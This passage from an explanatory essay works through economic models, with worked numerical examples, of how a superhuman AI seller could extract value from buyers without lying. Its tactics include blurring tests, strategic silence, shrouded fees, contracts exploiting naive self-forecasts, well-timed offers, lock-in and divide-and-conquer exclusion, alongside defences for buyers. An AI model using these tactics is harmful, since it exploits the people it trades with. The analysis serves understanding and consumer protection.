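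Ana's own beliefs matter too. If she values the machine at 70 and thinks that her value matches Ben's only 75% of the time, the package is worth −2.50 to her and she turns it down. If the AI has designed the bet for a match rate of 51% and she believes the rate is 50%, the package is worth −15 to her. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016) studies a single buyer and an outside signal that both sides see afterwards, such as how often people click on an advertisement whose placement the buyer was bidding for. It reports that even slight uncertainty about the buyer's beliefs can leave the seller with no better option than a simple scheme such as a take-it-or-leave-it price. Brooks and Du (2021) add that the best scheme may be too complicated for bidders to use.

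Ana can also defend herself by agreeing with Ben that both will say 70. Each then pays 70 and wins 10, which leaves the AI with only the 60 that the machine cost it. A right to cancel after the bet is settled would also help. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) explains that full extraction is impossible in general if no buyer may end up with a loss after the fact.

*An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions* (Nishimura, 2022) tested these auctions on 150 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, who were paired for 40 rounds of bidding with side bets. In one of the two versions, a bidder won 18 points if the other bid nothing and lost 42 if the other bid the maximum. The theory predicted that bidders would break even on average. Instead, they bid more than the item was worth to them and lost on average, and the seller's revenue was 24% above the prediction in one version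 and 83% above it in the other. Bidders weren't allowed to refuse, and Nishimura expects that some would have if they could. Some may have overbid out of spite, since a higher bid reduced the opponent's return from the side bet.

A superhuman seller may have little use for these bets. If it can predict Ana's value with 99% accuracy from something she can't influence, the bet does little more than charge her an extra 30 when the prediction is high, which is almost the same as a personalised price. If its predictions are barely better than chance, few people would accept the bets it would need.

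### Persuading people with true information

Ana knows what the machine is worth to her, but many buyers don't know whether a product will suit them, and a seller can influence them by choosing what information to provide. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a seller could gain this way from a rational buyer who knows exactly what the seller is doing. Their first example is a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its full result, but their argument applies equally to a sale.

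Suppose a machine is worth 160 to the 30% of buyers it suits and nothing to the rest. The price is 80, so a buyer who doesn't know whether it suits her will buy if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Without further information, buyers put the chance at 30%, so nobody buys.

An AI is selling a machine that suits 30 out of 100 people. It offers everyone a free test and tells them how the test works. The AI designs the test so that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the other 70. Someone who passes therefore has a 50% chance that the machine suits her, which is just enough for her to buy it. The 40 who fail learn that it doesn't suit them. The AI sells the machine to 60 people without lying, although it suits only 30 of them.

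Each machine still costs the AI 60, so the gains for the 100 people together are:

| | No test | Perfectly accurate test | The AI's chosen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| AI's profit | 0 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Buyers' gain | 0 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 0 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

Making the test less accurate doubles the AI's profit and eliminates the buyers' gain. It also destroys more than half of the total surplus, because 30 people buy machines that are useless to them. The buyers break even on average, so buying was reasonable for each of them, but half of those who bought are 80 worse off than if they had never met the AI.

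The AI has a reason to blur the test only because the price is fixed at 80. If it could also choose the price, it would do better to make the test perfectly accurate and charge 160, which would bring it the whole 3,000. The buyers would again gain nothing, but none of them would end up with a useless machine.

Persuasion also has a limit. Rational buyers' beliefs after the test must average out to the 30% they started from. If buyers need to be 50% sure before they buy, at most 30/50, or 60%, of them can reach that point. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the seller can't gain more in any other communication game with the same rational buyer, so the limit still applies if the seller is allowed to lie. A seller could exceed it only if buyers started with the wrong odds or drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw. Kamenica and Gentzkow regard systematic harm from persuasion as a sign of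 this kind of limited rationality.

Buyers can also look for more information. A buyer who has passed the AI's test is indifferent between buying and not buying, so even a slightly informative second opinion is worth having. If she can easily borrow a neighbour's machine for an afternoon, the AI has to offer a more accurate test.

### When buyers read silence as bad news

Suppose the AI knows how good each machine is and can prove it, but is free to say nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that it may gain nothing by staying silent.

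Suppose a machine the AI is selling is equally likely to be worth 100, 90, 80 or 70 to the buyer, and buyers will pay whatever they expect it to be worth. If the AI never revealed anything, they would pay the average, 85. The AI would therefore earn more by proving the quality of a machine worth 100 or 90. Buyers would conclude that the machines it says nothing about are worth 80 or 70, and would pay 75 for them. The AI would then want to prove that a machine is worth 80, so buyers would pay only 70 for any machine it says nothing about. Economists call this unravelling. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that under most theories of the time, full disclosure was best whenever credible announcements were possible.

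Unravelling depends on buyers being sure that the AI knows the quality. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their share price because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

In the example, suppose buyers think there is only a 50% chance that the AI has inspected any given machine. The AI reveals the 100s and 90s it has found and says nothing about the 80s and 70s. Buyers treat silence as slightly bad news and pay 81.67 for a machine the AI says nothing about. If they are right about the 50%, they break even on average, because the uninspected machines make up for the bad ones. But if the AI has inspected every machine, those it says nothing about are worth only 75 on average, and buyers lose 6.67 on each. The AI makes this money without saying anything false,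 because buyers underestimated how much it knew.

A buyer can close part of this gap by asking whether the AI has inspection results. An AI without any would gladly say so, but one that has them can't say the same without lying, so the buyer can infer from a refusal to answer that results exist. The AI could prevent this inference by adopting a policy of never answering such questions, but it would then have to stay silent even when it had an excellent machine to sell.

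Asking works only for facts that the buyer can think of. An AI might have noticed from ten thousand earlier sales that a certain bearing fails in damp workshops in the third year. The buyer won't ask about the bearing, and she has no reason to find the AI's silence suspicious. She could ask whether it knows anything that would change her mind, but a very well-informed seller knows something like that about almost any product, so a "yes" tells her little. Unravelling is therefore likely to protect her on familiar points such as age, mileage and running costs, but to fail on what only the AI has discovered. Legal duties to disclose may cover some of what she misses.

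### When people refuse to trade

A buyer who can't tell what the AI is hiding may decide not to trade at all. In 1970 George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how this can prevent trades that would have benefited both sides. Economists call the problem adverse selection because the better-informed side offers the deals that the other side should avoid.

Suppose the AI owns used machines, each worth between 0 and 100 to it as spare parts, with every value equally likely. Each machine is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer, so every sale would produce a gain. The AI knows what each machine is worth, but the buyer doesn't, and the AI tells her nothing. At a price of 60, the AI would sell only the machines worth less than 60 to it. These are worth 30 on average to the AI and 45 to the buyer, so she refuses to pay 60. No trade takes place at any other price *p* either,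 because the machines on offer are worth only three quarters of *p* to her on average.

If neither side knew the quality, the average machine would be worth 50 to the AI and 75 to her, and any price in between would suit both. The AI's knowledge eliminates this average surplus of 25, so the AI gains nothing either. The harm from such an advantage depends on the size of the potential gains from trade. If the machines were worth more than twice as much to her as to the AI, she could offer 100 for any of them and expect to profit, and the AI would sell them all.

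Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result in 1982. Under their assumptions, fully rational people who started with the same beliefs, and who have already made every exchange that benefits them for other reasons, never trade merely because one of them learns something new. Suppose an AI offers a person 50 for a share that would pay the same amount to either of them. If she has no need of cash and the AI has no reason to want the share except profit, the offer is evidence that the share is worth more than 50, and she should keep it.

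A person who knows the AI is better informed can protect herself by refusing to trade, though she also gives up any gain the deal would have brought her. Refusing protects her only if she recognises the AI's advantage, so the AI does best when people underestimate how much it knows.

An AI that people already distrust can still sell by stating what each machine is worth, if buyers trust its record of never lying. It can also give up its advantage, for example by letting an outside auditor confirm that the software setting the price never saw the inspection reports. The machines would then be worth an average of 75 to the buyer and 50 to the AI. The buyer could safely accept a price of 74, which would give the AI 24 of the 25 in gains from trade that they had lost because of her distrust.

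## Economic theory of contract terms that people misjudge

A buyer who suspects that the AI is hiding something can offer less or walk away. But if the contract states every fee and she misjudges what it will cost her, nothing alerts her to the problem. She may then accept a deal that leaves her worse off than no deal, because her freedom to refuse protects her only from deals that look bad to her.

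### A printer sold below cost

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson modelled markets where some buyers overlook part of the price when they choose a product. Economists call the overlooked part a shrouded attribute.

Suppose a printer costs 100 to make. The ink for it costs 10 to make and sells for 60, and no other ink fits. Half of all buyers don't think about ink when they choose a printer. The other half do, and they avoid buying it, for instance by printing their larger jobs at work. They would pay up to 10 to be spared that effort.

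Each inattentive buyer brings the seller a profit of 50 on ink, or 25 averaged over all buyers. Competing sellers use that money to undercut each other until the printer costs

100 − ½ × (60 − 10) = 75

An honest rival that sells both printer and ink at cost has to charge 110.

| | Printer | Ink, or effort to avoid it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive buyer | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Inattentive buyer | 75 | 60 | 135 |
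| Any buyer at the honest rival | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The rival might advertise that everyone else overcharges for ink. An inattentive buyer who sees the advertisement learns that she was about to pay 135, but she also learns to avoid the ink. She still buys the printer at 75 and pays 85 in all, 25 less than the rival charges. The rival gains no customer, and the other seller now loses 25 on her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it means that no seller profits from educating buyers, even if advertising is free.

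The hidden fee can last only if attentive buyers can avoid it with little effort. If avoiding the ink took an effort worth 40, the price plus that effort would come to 115, and they would choose the honest rival at 110. The effort therefore has to be worth less than 35.

Publishing the price of ink may not help. Gabaix and Laibson report very similar results for a version of the model in which everyone can see every price but the inattentive buyers don't think about ink.

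Some inattentive buyers would be better off not buying a printer at all. Suppose printing is worth 90 to one of them. Even the honest total of 110 is too much for her, but she sees a price of 75 and buys. When she discovers that ink costs 60, it makes sense to pay, because the 75 is already spent and printing is still worth 90 to her. She ends up 45 worse off than if she had never bought the printer. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015) call the effect of such mistakes on who enters a market "participation distortion".

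Competing sellers only break even, and inattentive buyers' losses pay for attentive buyers' cheap printers. An AI without competitors could keep that money. If printing is worth 120 to every buyer, each sale creates a surplus of 10. The AI could charge 110 for the printer and 60 for the ink. Attentive buyers would break even, while inattentive buyers would pay 170 and lose 50. The AI would make 60 on each inattentive buyer, six times the surplus.

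### Contracts built on a wrong forecast

People also misjudge their own future behavior. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) worked out the most profitable contracts for customers who overestimate their self-control. The firm prices each use below cost when the effort comes before the benefit, as with a gym, and above cost when the pleasure comes first, as with spending on a credit card. In both cases it also makes switching costly and puts fees late in the contract.

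For example, a woman expects to visit the gym eight times a month and values each visit at 10, so she expects to gain 10 a month by paying 70 for unlimited visits. If she goes three times, she loses 40.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, describe a casino guest who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. Once she has played, she will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers two options:

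- $6 per game
- the first game free, and ten more games for $49.99

A guest who correctly predicts her own behavior picks the first option, because a price of $6 will stop her after one game. A naive guest expects to play once whichever option she picks, so she takes the free game. Afterwards, ten more games are worth $50 to her, so she pays the $49.99. Judged by what she wanted when she arrived, the whole experience was worth $6, and she would have been $43.99 better off staying away.

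The casino doesn't have to know which guests are naive, because those guests pick the second option themselves. In Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade result, a generous offer from a better-informed party is a warning. The naive guest misses the warning because she trusts her own forecast of her future behaviour over the casino's.

Whether the casino has harmed her depends on which of her preferences count, since she does want the other ten games after playing the first. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that their menu is the same whether the casino or the guest forecasts correctly, but that any conclusion about harm depends on which of them is right.

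The problem is more serious with loans. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, modelled a borrower who plans to repay early and then puts it off. They judge a loan by her preferences when she signs, on the grounds that what she wants in one impatient week should not outweigh what she wanted in all the earlier weeks.

As a numerical example of their model, suppose that repaying an amount *x* at one time causes a borrower hardship equivalent to losing *x*²/200, so repaying 100 causes hardship of 50 and repaying 250 causes hardship of 312.5. When the first payment falls due, she gives later hardship only 40% of the weight she gave it when she signed. Lenders compete, charge no interest overall and break even.

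| | Borrower who knows the weight will be 40% | Borrower who expects 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows | 200 | 350 |
| Expects to repay | 100 early, 100 late | 187 early |
| Actually repays | 100 early, 100 late | 100 early, 250 late |
| Net gain from the loan | 100 | −12.5 |

The second borrower's contract lets her repay either 187 early, or 100 early and 250 late. The first schedule would cause her 175 of hardship. When she chooses, the second also feels like 175, because she gives the later hardship a weight of only 40% (50 + 0.4 × 312.5 = 175), so the lender needs to offer only a tiny concession to make her choose it. She had expected to give the later hardship a weight of 45%, which would have made the second schedule feel like about 191, so she was sure she would repay early. Her error of five percentage points turned a gain of 100 into a loss, and an error of one point would have done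 the same.

A weight of 40% is a severe case. If she gave later hardship 50% of its weight, she would still gain 50 from the loan. But these figures assume that lenders compete. An AI that was the only lender could lend her only 175 on the same two repayment schedules. It would collect 350 and make a profit of 175, although no loan to her could create a surplus of more than 100.

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for deferring small amounts of repayment. Under such a ban, a borrower who is slightly wrong about how they will repay makes only a slightly worse choice.

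### A chain of trades that leads back to the start

Critics of voluntary trade worried that an AI could ruin someone through a series of trades, each of which she accepted. The simplest version, which philosophers call a money pump, works on a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Such preferences can come from a reasonable-looking rule. Suppose a buyer always prefers whichever of two machines is better on at least two of three features:

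| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Quietness | B | C | A |
| Durability | C | A | B |

She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she owns A, she will pay 5 to swap it for C, another 5 to swap C for B, and another 5 to swap B for A. She has her old machine back and is 15 poorer, and the AI can offer her C again.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses chains like this to argue that such preferences are irrational. In its opening story, a dean trades three job contracts with a professor until the professor holds the first offer again and has lost $60. The money pump is weaker as a prediction about real people. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the victim has to treat each trade as her last, because anyone who looks at the whole chain can see that it ends in a loss. Another post, *Intransitive Preferences You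 Can’t Pump*, points out that there may be no fee small enough for her to accept at each swap.

A buyer would probably notice when the same machine came back. An AI could make the circle of swaps harder to spot by spreading them over several years and offering a new model of the machine each time. It would also need to keep other sellers away from her, since competition may undermine the money pump.

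### Terms made for one person

All these contracts work better for a seller that knows which mistakes a particular person makes. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a bank with no competitors. Suppose three quarters of its customers correctly predict how much they will overdraw, and the rest overdraw by $2 more than they expect, perhaps because they mistime their bills.

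If the bank can't tell the customers apart, its best overdraft fee is 50 cents per dollar, and each naive customer ends up $1 worse off than with no account. A higher fee would discourage useful overdrafts, and the bank would have to make the account itself cheaper to keep everyone. If the bank can identify the naive customers, it charges them $2 per dollar, and each ends up $4 worse off. The bank gains only about $1.13 of the extra $3 that each of them loses. The rest is wasted because the higher fee also stops them from making useful overdrafts.

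A buyer refuses a personalised price higher than the product is worth to her, but when she signs, that limit doesn't apply to a personalised fee she doesn't expect to pay.

Competition can reverse this result. If competing printer sellers could identify the buyers who overlook ink, they would try to win them by cutting the printer's price to 50. Those buyers would then pay a total of 110 instead of 135, while attentive buyers would lose their subsidy and pay 110 instead of 85. In the bank example, by contrast, identifying naive customers makes both groups worse off under perfect competition, because naive customers pay a higher, more wasteful fee and the others lose their subsidy.

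An AI can also learn which products look better than they are. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that knows this about its products and users who find out slowly. In the model, the platform's AI helps users if the false impression fades quickly and harms them if it lasts. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, the platform learns this from the experiences of similar users, so an AI can use data on the first people a product disappoints to choose whom to offer it to next.

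Complexity gives the AI another advantage. If a contract has only 20 conditions, each of which may or may not apply, they can combine in more than a million ways. An AI could price every combination and make its profit on the few that a particular customer is likely to trigger but unlikely to consider. Even if every clause were in plain English, she couldn't work out what the contract would cost her.

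### Learning, refusing and using software

People learn from fees they have already paid. Gabaix and Laibson expect each hidden fee to fall as buyers learn about it, and firms to invent new ones. An AI could invent them much faster than a marketing department could.

*The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models consumers who decide how much effort to put into understanding contracts. More people make the effort when the terms are worse for those who don't, so a seller that takes more from each victim has fewer victims. The model also implies that some consumer protections backfire, because people who feel safer make less effort to understand contracts, and firms then take more from each person who doesn't understand them.

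Being able to read a contract protects a customer less if the contract takes a lot of effort to understand. If reading it properly takes an evening she values at 30, she has little reason to read a contract that she expects to cost her 20 in hidden fees. Over 40 such contracts, she loses 800. An AI that makes its contracts harder to read increases how much it can take before reading them is worth her time.

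She can refuse to sign anything she can't read, but she would lose the good deals among those contracts. A better defence is to ask for the most she could ever owe under the contract and have that number written in as a cap. The AI can't lie about the number or break the cap, and she can treat a refusal to give one as a warning. This works for the printer if the cap covers a fixed amount of printing. It doesn't help the casino guest, who knows the price of ten more games and is wrong only about whether she will want them. She needs to limit her spending beforehand, for example by bringing only $6. Courts can also refuse to enforce the most one-sided terms as unconscionable.

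Software could read contracts for a customer, work through a million combinations of conditions, and forecast her behaviour from her own records. Before she bought a gym membership, for example, it could remind her that she went three times a month last year. But software makes mistakes too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that AI shopping agents are much easier to exploit than people because their biases are uniform and predictable. In its model, sellers and the platform each learn by trial and error that exploiting those biases is profitable, without any agreement between them. If millions of people rely on the same program to read their contracts, an AI seller that finds one kind of clause the program misjudges can use it against all of them.

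## Economic theory of dependence and of deals made with many people separately

A buyer can understand a contract, correctly predict her own behaviour and still end up worse off from dealing with the AI. She may come to depend on it before they agree on the price, or its deals with other people may take away her alternatives.

### Spending first and bargaining afterwards

Suppose a small firm wants an AI supplier to run its stock control. The firm must first spend 30 adapting its systems, and the adaptation is worthless with any other supplier. The adapted systems will bring the firm 50, minus whatever the AI charges. If the AI's own costs are negligible, the project creates a surplus of 20.

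The two sides bargain over the price once the work is done. By then the firm has spent the 30 and can't recover it, so they are dividing 50 instead of 20. An even split gives each side 25, which leaves the firm with a loss of 5. Accepting still makes sense, because refusing would cost the firm the whole 30. A firm that doesn't foresee this will start and regret it, and one that does will never start, so the potential gain of 20 is lost.

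Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. The AI doesn't need great bargaining skill to make the firm lose money, since it only has to get more than 40% of the 50. The patient AI that took 92% in the bargaining models would leave the firm with 4 and a loss of 26. The most the firm can lose is the 30 it spent, which happens if the AI collects all 50, or two and a half times the surplus of 20.

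*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher. The press costs him $4,000 a day in capital and $1,500 a day to run, so he breaks even at the agreed rent of $5,500. Once the press is in place, moving it would earn him the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. The publisher could therefore push the rent down to about $2,500 before the owner preferred to take the press away. If a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first can't push the rent below that. Many publishers may have wanted the press before he installed it, but that no longer helps him. In 1985 the economist Oliver Williamson called this shift from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

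As the example of the second publisher suggests, the firm could protect itself by keeping its systems usable with another supplier. If its adapted systems would still bring it 35 with that supplier, it would never accept less than 35 from the AI, and it would come out at least 5 ahead. A firm that fears hold-up therefore has a reason to choose standard equipment over equipment made for one supplier, even if the standard version works less well.

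Either side can be the dependent one. A daily newspaper can't wait for another press, so the press's owner could demand a higher rent the night before an edition. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. If the AI had paid for the adaptation, the AI would be the one that could lose money. Sharing the cost in the same proportion as the later gains solves the problem for both sides. For example, if each pays 15 and later gets 25, each gains 10.

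### What a long contract fixes and what it leaves open

The firm can also agree on a price before it spends anything. At a price of 10, each side gains 10. Even a perfect bargainer can't get more than 20 while the firm can still walk away without a loss. The AI has reason to offer such a contract to customers who expect hold-up, since otherwise they won't deal with it. With customers who don't expect it, the AI gains more by leaving the price open.

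Most of the misbehaviour that Klein and colleagues describe involves breaking or bending the contract. For example, the publisher claims that business is poor to get the rent lowered, or the press owner invents breakdowns. An AI that keeps to formally fair exchange doesn't break or bend the contract, so it can exploit only what the contract leaves open.

In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, which made closed metal car bodies. General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, which protected Fisher's investment in machinery. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, capped it at what other customers paid, and required arbitration of disputes. Demand for closed cars then grew so quickly that Fisher was making far more bodies with each dollar of capital, and General Motors came to think the price formula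 was much too generous. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed this history, but it illustrates how a careful contract can go wrong without anyone breaking it.

Gaps like these matter more when one side foresees more than the other. Suppose the firm's contract with the AI fixes the price of stock control at 10. The tax rules then change, and the system becomes useless without an update that the contract doesn't cover. The firm would pay up to 40 for the update, because it could then earn 50 by spending a further 10. If it pays 40, it loses its entire 30, as if there had been no contract.

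If neither side saw the tax change coming, the firm was unlucky, and a different surprise might have put the AI in the weaker bargaining position instead. But an AI that foresees more than the firm can propose clauses for the events that would hurt it and not mention those that would hurt the firm. If it knew about the tax change, it could offer stock control for free, beat every competitor for the contract, and then charge up to 50 for the update.

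Reputation gives customers some protection. Klein and colleagues describe how a customer can pay a supplier a little more than its costs, so that the supplier would lose valuable future business by exploiting the customer. This works if that business is worth more than the gain from exploiting the customer once. When both sides estimate that gain correctly, the customer pays enough to prevent exploitation. When the customer underestimates it, the customer may pay too little, and a supplier with much better foresight will often know this. But an AI with a million customers who tell each other how it treats them has a great deal of future business to lose.

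Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, offer a remedy that requires less foresight. They distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything else. When it costs too much to list everything, one party can buy all the residual rights, which is what they mean by ownership. If the firm owns its copy of the stock-control software and may let anyone modify it, and another programmer would write the update for 8, the AI can't charge more than 8, even if the firm didn't foresee the tax change. But the AI loses the rights the firm gains, so it has less reason to improve the software. Many subscription contracts instead leave the supplier free to change the service.

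### Cheap in the first year, expensive in the second

A customer is locked in when she depends on a supplier because switching has become costly. Suppose a bookkeeping service costs any supplier 60 a year to provide, customers need it for two years, and changing suppliers costs a customer 25 in retraining and lost records. In the second year, a customer will stay at any price up to 85, because a new supplier would charge at least 60 and the move would cost her 25.

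Suppliers know this, so each new customer is worth 25 to them later. If they compete hard for her at the start, the first-year price falls to 35. She then pays 35 and 85, or 120 in total, which is what the service costs to supply, so the early discount fully offsets the later extra charge. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey markets where firms use introductory offers and price wars to win customers they can charge more later. They write that such competition can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer.

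The discount offsets the charge only if competition forces suppliers to give customers the profits they expect to earn later. Suppose leaving an existing supplier costs 5, and an AI enters with a service that appears to cost the same to leave but will actually cost 25.

| Two years of bookkeeping | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that cost 5 to leave | 55 | 65 | 120 |
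| Competing suppliers that all cost 25 to leave | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| AI that costs 25 to leave but seems to cost 5 | 55 | 85 | 140 |

The customer compares 55 with 55 and sees no difference. The AI keeps the extra 20 because nobody else knew it was there to compete for. The discount can also go to someone who won't pay the later, higher price, as when a manager gets the cheap first year and leaves her successor the expensive second one.

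In these examples the customer pays too much but may still be better off than without the service. She can end up worse off if she gives up her old way of doing the work. Suppose a firm has been doing its own books for 90 a year, and dismisses its bookkeepers when the AI offers to do the work for 55. Hiring and training new ones would cost 50. If no other supplier exists, the AI can charge up to 140 in the second year. The firm then pays 195 over two years, compared with 180 if it had kept its bookkeepers. It should insist at the start on a second-year price of no more than 125.

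A fixed renewal price therefore protects the customer from the start. So does anything that makes leaving easier, such as a right to take her records in a format other suppliers can use. How much these protections matter depends on the size of switching costs, which field studies have measured in several markets.

### Choosing the day to make an offer

The AI can also gain without making anyone dependent on it, by waiting until a person's alternatives are at their worst. In the earlier example, the machine costs the AI 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, and another seller offers it at 85. Suppose the AI can tell from service records that the buyer's old machine will fail in a week. Today she could order from the other seller without losing any work, so the AI can't charge more than 85. On the day of the failure, the other seller would still need five days to deliver, and each day without a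 machine costs her 3. Buying from him would then cost her 100 in total, so the AI, which can deliver at once, can charge 100.

The AI didn't cause the failure and said nothing false. It only kept quiet for a week, though courts sometimes look critically at bargains made in an emergency.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. It would earn 25 by selling today and 40 by selling on the day of the failure. If there is more than a 37.5% chance that she will notice the problem and order from the other seller in the meantime, the AI should make its offer now. An AI that can predict both her behaviour and her machine's can work out whether to wait.

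She can also choose a better time to bargain. She might replace the machine while it still runs, or pay a little for the right to buy one at 85 at any time in the coming year. Klein and colleagues mention a publisher who keeps standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having. These precautions use up real resources, so the fear of a well-timed offer leaves people worse off even if the AI never makes one.

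### Offers that each person accepts and the group regrets

In the cases so far, the AI gains from one person's weak position. It can also weaken everyone's position by making each person an offer worth accepting.

Suppose the AI already supplies three workshops, and a rival would enter the market if at least two of them were free to buy from it. The rival's entry would lower prices and leave each workshop 10 better off. If the rival stays out, the AI earns 8 more from each workshop, or 24 in all. The AI gains less than the workshops lose because they buy less at the higher price, and neither side benefits from the sales that don't happen.

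The AI offers contracts that forbid customers to buy from anyone else. Aaron Director and Edward Levi of the University of Chicago argued in 1956 that such contracts would not be profitable unless they had some other benefit. A customer who loses 10 by signing wants at least 10 in return, and three such payments total 30, which is more than the 24 at stake.

But the AI needs only two of the three customers. If it pays two of them 10 each to sign, only one remains free, so the rival stays out. The AI spends 20 to earn 24. The two who signed lose nothing, while the third loses 10 without having agreed to anything.

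Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed that keeping a rival out can cost even less. If a workshop expects the other two to sign, it also expects the rival to stay out whether or not that workshop signs. It then loses nothing by signing, so it will sign for a cent. If all three think this way, the AI keeps almost the entire 24. The workshops would all be better off if they all refused, and none of them would then want to sign alone for a cent. Everyone signing and nobody signing are therefore both equilibria, and what each workshop does depends on what it expects the others to do. In the paper's example, a rival needs 15 of 100 customers, so the seller has to sign up only 86.

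In a comment published in 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston stressed that the outcome depends heavily on whether the seller can offer different buyers different terms. If the AI must offer all three workshops the same terms, it can't afford to pay everyone 10, so it profits only if they fail to coordinate. If it can pay two and ignore the third, which economists call divide and conquer, it profits even when the workshops see exactly what is happening.

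The AI can do even better by approaching the workshops one at a time, in full view of the others. If the first refused, the AI would still find it worthwhile to pay the other two 10 each. Refusing would therefore achieve nothing, so the first workshop may as well sign for a cent. The second then reasons that if it refused, the AI would pay the third 10, so it signs for a cent too. The AI has now shut out the rival for two cents, and needed only to be able to afford the larger payments, not to make them.

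Rasmusen and colleagues describe a case with 100 customers in which the seller needs 90 signatures, each customer would lose 14, and the seller would gain 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers for their losses would cost the seller 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would gain. But if the seller approaches the customers one at a time, they all sign for nothing. This result depends on the seller making take-it-or-leave-it offers. If customers could bargain, one whose signature was decisive could demand a large share of the profit.

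Laboratory subjects behave partly as the theory predicts. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) reports that sellers who made their offers in sequence shut out the rival significantly more often than those who made them all at once. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) let buyers talk to each other. This made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous when the seller had to make everyone the same offer, but sellers who could offer buyers different terms responded with divide-and-conquer offers.

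Fumagalli and Motta (2006) found that exclusive contracts may fail to keep out a rival seller when the buyers are firms that compete fiercely with each other. A firm that doesn't sign can use the rival's cheaper supplies to take its competitors' customers. Its orders alone may then grow large enough to bring the rival in, so nobody signs. Households don't compete with each other in this way, so they are more exposed than firms.

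### Making refusal expensive

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) covers cases like this in one general model. When a party makes public offers to many people and leaves each just willing to accept, its profit equals the total surplus minus the sum of what they would each get by refusing. The party can therefore gain either by creating more value or by making refusal worse. If the deals affect only those who sign, it has to compensate them and the outcome is efficient. If the deals hurt those who refuse, it tends to make too many deals. In one of Segal's examples, shareholders sell to a raider who will loot the company, because each fears being left holding shares after the others have sold.

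An AI that can make each person's deal depend on everyone's answers can take more. Suppose it offers the three workshops one agreement. If all accept, each pays the AI just under 10 and the AI lets the rival in. If one refuses, the other two must buy only from the AI, and this keeps the rival out. A workshop that expects the others to accept would lose 10 by refusing, which is more than the payment, so it accepts.

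| Compared with free entry by the rival | AI | Three workshops together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays two workshops 10 each | +4 | −10 | −6 |
| All sign for almost nothing | +24 | −30 | −6 |
| All pay the AI to let the rival in | +30 | −30 | 0 |

The last arrangement wastes nothing, and the workshops are as badly off as in the second row. But it works only if every answer matters, which is hard to arrange with many people. Segal shows that a small chance of replies getting lost is enough to make it fail. Among thousands of people, some will always fail to answer, so one more refusal changes nothing. An AI could use such a scheme more easily on a few large customers than on the public.

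### How buyers can protect each other

The workshops could bargain as a group. Together they would lose 30, so they would ask for at least that much, more than the 24 the AI stands to gain. They could get the same result by agreeing beforehand to share whatever the AI pays any of them. If it then offered two of them 11 each, every workshop would get 7.33 after sharing, and signing would no longer be worthwhile.

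A group needs time to form, and the AI can act before it does. Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely when customers can communicate easily, but they note that a seller can make sudden offers that expire before customers have talked to each other. The AI can also offer people separate deals that require them not to join a group. Segal mentions "yellow dog" contracts, in which workers agreed one by one not to join a union.

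Conditional acceptance needs less organisation. The rival could collect orders that become binding only if at least two workshops place them. A workshop risks nothing by signing such an order, so it no longer has to fear holding out alone. This stops the AI from getting signatures for a cent, but the AI could still pay two workshops 11 each to stay out and make a profit of 2. A rule that everyone must get the same offer would prevent that, because paying all three workshops 11 each would cost 33, more than the AI would gain.

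The law can also refuse to enforce exclusive contracts, which stops every version above that relies on them, but an AI might then use lock-in instead. If changing suppliers costs each workshop more than 10, a rival that would save each of them only 10 can't win them over, and two locked-in workshops keep it out just as two exclusive contracts would. The AI could have locked them in by offering a cheap first year, which each of them was glad to accept. Lowering the cost of switching would prevent this.

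## Law: what a better-informed or stronger party may do

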